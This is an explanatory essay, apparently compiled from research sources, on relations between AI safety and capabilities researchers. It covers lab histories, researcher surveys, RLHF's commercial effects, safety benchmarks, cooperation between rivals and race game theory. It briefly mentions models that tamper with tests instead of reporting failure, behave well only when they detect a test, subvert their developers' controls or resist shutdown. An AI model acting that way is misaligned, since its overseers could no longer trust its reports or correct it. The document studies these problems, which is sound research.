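# Coordination between AI safety and AI capabilities researchers

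## Who are the safety and capabilities researchers, and why are they so closely connected?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants, or into agents that act on a computer by themselves. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, because training them takes specialised chips and a lot of money. Some researchers at these companies work on capabilities, trying to make the models more powerful, and others work on safety, trying to keep them from doing harm. The two groups often share an employer and a history, and many people in both think the technology could end in disaster.

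### What the two groups do

*Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Much of it concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. In a typical experiment, a pretraining researcher might change the mix of documents, train one small model on the old mix and one on the new, and compare how well they predict text that neither was trained on. If the new mix leads to better predictions, and still does as the models get bigger, it is used to train the next large model.

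*Safety research* is work meant to reduce the harm AI systems could do, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. A safety researcher might disguise requests for dangerous instructions as fiction or homework, record which ones the model answers, and give those to a colleague who trains a filter. *Alignment*, one part of safety research, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An alignment researcher might give a model a programming task that it cannot complete honestly, count how often it tampers with the tests instead of reporting that it failed, then change the training and count again.

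A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are usual examples. One team at such a company may be keeping a training run going across thousands of chips while another tests a finished model before release. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. To study it, a researcher might ask volunteers with no training in biology to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Half would have a model's help and half only a search engine, so the researcher could see whether the model makes a difference.

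Safety and capabilities researchers differ in purpose, so they can't be told apart by employer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), a large survey, defined safety research for its respondents as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. The word "primarily" matters because one person can have both aims. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote one of the first widely read lists of technical safety problems in 2016, and in the following years led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. Research that meets the survey's definition may still make models more useful, because the definition covers the work's aims and not its effects.

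### Three labs that began with a warning

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, machine intelligence far above the human level, and warned early about its dangers. Hassabis has said that as such systems get close, it might be best to pause work on improving performance and have the world's best mathematicians help analyse them in minute detail. Scott Alexander, who recounted this history on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, guessed that the reasoning behind the company was that if careful people gathered all the talent in one place, they could check their work at leisure and nobody would need to race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2022 Alexander doubted how much of that plan was left.

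OpenAI made the plan harder to carry out. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched it in 2015 as a non-profit, with a founding statement that gave equal weight to the good that human-level AI could do and the damage it could cause "if built or used incorrectly". Altman said around that time that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. His reason for building it anyway, as Alexander relays it, was that a powerful AI might help against other dangers, such as an asteroid strike. Alexander found this weak. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put extinction-level asteroid impacts at 0.0001% per century and extinction from building AI too fast at 10%. The argument is stronger for engineered plagues or nuclear war. Altman also worried that a few rich owners might keep all the gains from AI, and a non-profit seemed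 to offer some protection against that.

In 2021, a group that included several safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they presented as a more careful company. Its leaders have given two main reasons for training frontier models. The first is that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. The second is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

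All three arguments for building AI rest on the belief that someone else would build it anyway, and do it worse. That belief may have been correct each time, but each new lab also gave the others a rival. Alexander thought that OpenAI's creation "probably started a race" with DeepMind.

Founders' warnings are weak evidence of motive on their own, because warning that a technology is powerful also advertises it and attracts idealistic staff and money. Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists. These are overlapping movements, the first devoted to clearer reasoning and the second to doing the most good with limited resources, and AI risk is a central concern in both. Still, the leaders kept giving such warnings long after their companies had found customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation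 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and Altman's description of superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Staff in both capabilities and safety research have said the same. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of capabilities research, on pretraining, there and at OpenAI. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people tend to soften their words for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)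 reported. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger called the risk from present models low but shared the belief that AI could kill all humans if development continues.

### The main groups today

Safety teams inside the labs can study the most capable models most closely, often before release. Hubinger's team is one of these, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own. Outside the labs, independent evaluators test models or safety practices. METR, a Berkeley non-profit founded by Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research in London looks for deceptive behaviour. The British government runs its own testing body, the AI Security Institute.

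Academic safety research is older than two of the three labs. Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned since at least 2014 that a very capable system may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they wanted. Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, whose work helped make today's systems possible, has turned to safety. Non-profits also do research. Redwood Research studies how to use models safely even if the models try to subvert their developers' controls, and AI Impacts runs the survey of researchers that the definition of safety research above comes from. The Center for AI Safety combines research with public advocacy, and in 2023 gathered hundreds of signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners such as PauseAI want development to stop until someone can show it is safe. The Future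 of Life Institute both campaigns and gives grants.

A few donors provide much of the non-profits' funding. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Another is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind, so the same people have funded safety research and frontier labs. Some safety groups also receive money or free use of models from the labs.

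The two groups are close partly because of their shared origins, but more because of practical need. Safety researchers need strong models to study, and the strongest are inside the companies. They also need the same skills as capabilities researchers, so people can move easily between the two kinds of work. The labs, in turn, cannot sell a model that ignores its users or tells them how to make weapons. Supporters of this arrangement compare it to aviation, where the engineers who build aircraft and those who keep them from crashing belong to one profession. Alexander compared it less favorably to a "fossil fuel community" that includes both Exxon and Greenpeace. By July 2026, the two groups agreed on enough to make a joint political demand. More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development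 if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### How worried are AI researchers in general?

People who sign statements or join a company with safety in its founding story are self-selected. The survey by Grace and colleagues is the usual reference for the wider field. In October 2023 they contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. They tried to include everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Almost all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.

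| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

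The mean answer to the question in the top row was much higher than the median, at 16.2%, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives alongside its own poll of the audience at a Harvard event. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up. (The Harvard audience's median fell in the 40–60% range, which says a good deal about who comes to such events.)

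Some researchers reject the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" point of view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the charge of bias. She points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the sample, but a weaker reply to Dietterich's objection, because people who have barely considered a question may take a cue from being asked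 it.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used an open-ended question that didn't suggest any answers. In June and July 2024, they asked researchers who had published AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and kept 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, ahead of misuse, misinformation and lost jobs, and 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks. The usable answers came from about 4% of those invited, compared with 15% for Grace's survey.

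The two results are mostly compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which are already here. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a similar ranking, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The 5% median shows that experts as a group do not dismiss the danger, but it is a poor guide to how large the danger is. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The most eminent researchers also disagree. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the same line of work, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum*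 (2025) lists their estimates as 20%, 10–20% and under 0.01%, respectively, with the caution that people mean different things by "doom".

The disagreement may come partly from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little of the safety literature, and that those who know least are the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. These findings are equally consistent with the arguments persuading those who study them and with only worried people choosing to study them, though safety researchers will take them as proof of the first explanation.

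The Grace figures date from 2023, and AI has changed enormously since, yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used them as its human benchmark in November 2026. Opinion may have shifted since the Grace survey. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half supported slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Safety research already had broad support in 2023, when 70% of Grace's respondents wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

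Most researchers in the field want more safety work, and the same few companies employ many of the people who work on safety and on capabilities. This raises three questions. How do these researchers, and the rival companies they work for, cooperate in practice, and where does competition hinder them? If the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near the median researcher's estimate of 5%, what right does a developer have to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it? And since the labs have most of the money and computing power, and decide who may examine their models, does this distort what safety researchers study and what they are willing to say?

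## Can safety research be done without making AI more capable?

Much safety research can be done without making AI more capable, but the safety research that changed AI products most also helped to sell them. A *capability externality* is a gain in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. Such gains could lead to dangerous systems sooner. They also make safety results awkward to share, because a rival may use the results to build a better product. The size of these gains depends heavily on the kind of research.

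### How feedback training made chatbots useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Ask it how to fix a dripping tap and it may reply with three more questions about taps, since questions often come in lists online. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. RLHF turns those judgements into training:

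1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each new request, and people choose between them. For the tap, they would probably prefer the answer that starts with turning off the water.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
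4. The language model answers many more requests, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts it toward answers with high scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it began, because it might otherwise find strange text that fools the reward model.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step in alignment. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they approved of. He expected problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he wanted to get the simple version working first, so that researchers could study its failures and build more ambitious versions, such as two models debating in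 front of a human judge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to be very useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model had less knowledge, but customers would have considered it the better product. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

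Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Because safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, he expected them to contribute little to capabilities. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models were and led to a more abrupt jump later. His "wild guess" was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

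Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect on capabilities was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over that. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so his estimate amounted to an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano accepted was possible. Christiano thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected Google and Microsoft to start racing.

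Neither Christiano nor Habryka had good evidence on what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and saw only modest differences between them. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so aggressively in early 2023 that he considered it unsellable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training data, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

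One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that its harms have to be weighed against its benefits. This is correct, but it means early RLHF was worthwhile only if safety researchers used the head start. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work he had planned did not succeed with models the size of GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

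### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

RLHF is only one method. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at the wider field through its benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They asked whether a better score on a safety benchmark meant a safer model or just a more capable one.

They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted average of these scores that best separated the models. This single "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation between models. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the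 reverse order. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| What a high score should mean | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers about long passages (used to study how people could supervise stronger AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Resistance to common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
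| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as organ transplants | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to prompts people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. On the last two in the table, more capable models did markedly worse.

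How closely a safety measure tracks capability can depend on the formula used. One example is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the outcome (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier score and accuracy, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

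"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines *safetywashing* as presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. A company may do this for publicity, and a researcher may do it to win a grant. Work can also pass as safety research just because a safety team produced it. One of the paper's examples is a bias test called BBQ. Its control version has clear-cut questions and mostly tests reading comprehension, but Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a safety metric.

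These correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores. They don't measure capability externalities, the extent to which safety research makes models more capable. They are mainly useful for choosing what to work on. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), adamk, Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, and to leave those that shrink to capabilities researchers. A commenter objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so a correlation may only reflect how the field happened to develop. The lead author agreed that the figures depend on which models are in the sample and may not last. Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research. Their data don't establish this, because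 a poor test of human oversight doesn't show whether research on oversight is worthwhile.

Later studies have supported the warning but complicated it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

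*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests for AI agents. In one test, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge when accuracy on safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe. On the test's main measure, answering "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models. Small samples were also misleading. Two tests seemed to trade off strongly among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the trade-off was absent among 18.

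More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes capability and safety as only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. This is evidence that researchers can improve safety separately from capability, and it is more direct than any correlation.

### What can rivals safely share?

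A government deciding whether to work with a rival on AI safety needs to know more than how a benchmark correlates with capability. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered this decision, mainly for the United States and China, and cited RLHF as a case where safety work also improves performance. For each area of research, they asked whether joint work would advance the most capable AI anywhere, and whether it would help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. They also asked whether it would expose sensitive information, such as weak points in a country's power grid or computer networks, and whether it would give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

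| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

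Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model from theft. They rank best because they record what both sides already know. Verification mechanisms check claims a developer has already made about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, so they rarely reveal how to build a better model. The main risks of verification are that inspectors learn too much about a data centre, or that one side builds in a way to cheat. Developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce the second risk.

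Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" is a good way to test its limits, but also makes it better at many tasks. Shared infrastructure has a similar problem, since a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and the researchers left assessing the benefits of each area to future work. Protocols are low in risk largely because they contain little new, which also limits how much they can improve safety. Verification can improve safety more, because rivals are unlikely to trust an agreement on AI that neither can check. The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised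 use of nuclear weapons.

### Choosing what to speed up and what to publish

These choices rest on the idea of *differential development*, which means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, extended it to technology policy in general, using low-emission technology as a model. A government might delay a risky technology, or speed up the development of a defence against it, a way to make it safer, or a substitute for it.

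Safety research can be worthwhile even if it also makes AI somewhat more capable. If a project brings dangerous systems two weeks closer but saves safety researchers ten weeks of work, they end up eight weeks ahead. Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much closer ChatGPT brought dangerous systems, but neither estimated how much time safety researchers gained, so their exchange could not settle whether RLHF was worth it.

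Slowing capabilities research is harder because many developers have to act together. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) acknowledges this difficulty but argues that even one extra year before superintelligence might lower the total risk. A delay of centuries probably would not, because alignment research would bring diminishing returns while other dangerous technologies continued to emerge.

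A single research group can't slow the field, but it can decide what to publish. AI researchers usually share their results, and the exceptions have been voluntary. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group in Berkeley, began to keep most new results private by default, partly to avoid helping capabilities research. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months out of concern about misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends a milder step, that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious people. A technique that makes AI obey its operator more precisely also works for a bad operator, which is a different concern from a capability externality.

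Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023), a survey of the method's flaws, argues that if companies disclosed more about their training, safety researchers would understand RLHF better and outsiders could hold the companies to account. Publishing RLHF let every lab copy it, but also let people outside OpenAI look for its weaknesses. If one lab keeps a safety technique secret, the technique protects only that lab's users, even though a less careful rival may need it most.

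Publishing part of a result often makes sense. A lab could announce that its model gave dangerous help in a biology test but withhold the prompts that produced it. Full secrecy is easiest to justify when a result would help capabilities a lot and few safety researchers could use it.

### Does technical safety work do net harm?

Some critics think that technical safety work as a whole makes things worse, because it helps labs scale up and look responsible. RLHF is the best evidence that it helps them scale up. But even Habryka's estimate of the time lost was a matter of weeks, and it covered the whole release of ChatGPT. Every other kind of safety research would also need to have lost more time than it gained, and nobody has shown that this is true of, for example, verification work, which gives a lab almost nothing to sell.

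Benchmarks could miss part of the harm, though. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent does not raise the model's mathematics score, but it removes a good reason not to release the model. Bucknall and colleagues also note that safety advances may make a system more suitable for deployment. If the release brings in money for a larger model, the filter has helped the lab scale up, even though benchmarks would show no link between the filter and capability.

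Ren and colleagues show how easily a company can present general progress as safety, which gives some support to the charge that safety work makes labs look responsible. The harm depends on whether this delays regulation or reassures people who ought to be worried, which they did not measure. It also matters what labs would do without the research. Christiano expected them to patch the same problems in cruder ways and carry on. If so, abandoning the research would leave their products less safe without slowing the labs much.

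*Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could become tools for censorship, but it opposes halting alignment research. It cites reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots and the greater damage that AI systems could do as they act with less supervision.

The claim that safety research does more harm than good is therefore too broad, but it is plausible for some projects, most of all those that a product team would fund anyway, such as making an assistant follow instructions better. It is least plausible for research on problems that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

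### What changes when AI systems do the research?

Until recently, people did the research on both safety and capabilities, and a better model was mainly a product. When AI systems do much of the work, a better model can also do better research on either one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes two feedback loops in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In one, more capable systems help build even more capable ones. In the other, systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe. A capability gain can then help safety as well as harm it, because a model that programs better can also run more safety experiments. How labs divide their computing power between the two loops becomes very important.

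According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. An AI system that tries a new mix of training data can check whether the resulting model predicts text better. No comparable measure shows whether a model would betray its users in an untested situation. The flaws that Ren and colleagues found would matter more if research were automated. An automated researcher told to raise a TruthfulQA score could do so by making the model more knowledgeable, and its developers might count that as safety work. For this reason, adamk and colleagues warn against spending what may be a small safety budget on goals that amount to raising intelligence.

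Speed is another problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, AI systems at each level of capability have half as long to work on safety before more powerful ones replace them. More computing power for safety could make up for some of the lost time, but labs in a race have strong reasons to use that power for capabilities instead.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that researchers should try extremely hard to automate alignment work, because making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work in a short time, perhaps more than people could do alone. He also thinks developers must be able to hold back more capable systems while that work goes on. A model that does safety research may be unsafe, and people will need time to check its results before they rely on them to build its successor.

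## Why would competing labs neglect safety, and what would make them cooperate?

A lab may want several more months to check its safety work but not take them, because a rival could use that time to pull ahead. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when this happens and what would change it.

### Two labs and one decision

Suppose two labs can each either rush out a new model or be careful, testing it thoroughly and holding it back if the tests go badly. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and cover everything a lab cares about. If both labs are careful, each gets 3. A lab that rushes alone takes most of the market and gets 4, leaving the careful lab with 1. If both rush, neither gets ahead and both sell worse products, so each gets 2.

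| Lab A | Lab B | A's payoff | A's payoff with a shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | Rushes | 1 | −1 |
| Rushes | Careful | 4 | 2 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 2 | 0 |

In the third column, if B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing either way, and B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Both labs could sincerely prefer a careful industry and still end up in a *race to the bottom*, where each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so.

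Now suppose that rushing might cause a catastrophe that hurts both labs, so both payoffs fall by 2 whenever either lab rushes, as shown in the last column. If B is careful, A does better by being careful too (3 against 2). If B rushes, A still does better by rushing (0 against −1). There are now two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both rush, because in each case neither lab gains by changing course alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

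A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) to A on average, and rushing is worth 2*p*. Being careful is better for A only if *p* is above one half.

The larger the shared loss, the less confident A needs to be that B will be careful. If the loss is *d* instead of 2, A should be careful whenever *p* is above 1/*d*, so with a loss of 10 it needs only a little more than a 10% chance that B will be careful. But if A is certain that B will rush, no loss is big enough to change its choice, because it suffers the loss either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues along these lines that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision, however large it is. That holds only if a second rusher adds little danger. If each lab loses 2 when one lab rushes but 4 when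 both do, A gets −2 by rushing against a rusher and −1 by being careful, so it should be careful whatever B does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three outcomes in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable but *pacing* is, meaning that both firms advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate risk, either can happen.

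The boundaries depend on three numbers: *g*, the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed; *α*, how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit; and *β*, how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing becomes possible when the rate of disaster reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)*α*. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, since firms that wait for it give up less growth. In one example from the middle range, a leader keeps racing because slowing down against a rival that never does would leave it worse off, though only by about 1.5%.

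Labs also interact repeatedly, so the threat of future rushing can keep them careful now. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives the condition for this, which we can apply to the first game, without the shared risk. A lab that cheats gains 1 now, but if its rival notices, both rush from then on and the lab that cheated loses 1 in every later round. If cheating is always detected, cooperation can last as long as each lab values the next round at least 50% as much as the current one. If cheating is detected only one time in ten, each lab must value the next round at least 91% as much. Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder, and so does a belief that the race will soon be over.

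### A race between many teams

Real races can have more than two competitors, and safety comes in degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races often cites, models both features. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

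Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, A wins by 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If B drops its safety level to 0.5, B wins instead, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by neglecting safety.

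Suppose first that the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and a maximum capability of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so there is a 25% chance of disaster. The model's formulas give these chances for other cases with the same maximum:

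| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity between teams increases the danger in every version of the model, and adding teams nearly always does too. The exception is a race that depends mostly on skill and in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks with safety in such a race, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

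### Why can more information raise the danger?

The table also shows that the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows nothing has to choose its safety level for an average case, in which it has a fair chance of winning without cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. If the leader's safety level is *s* and its lead is *Δ*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below *s*. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, that level is only 0.3, which means a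 70% chance of disaster.

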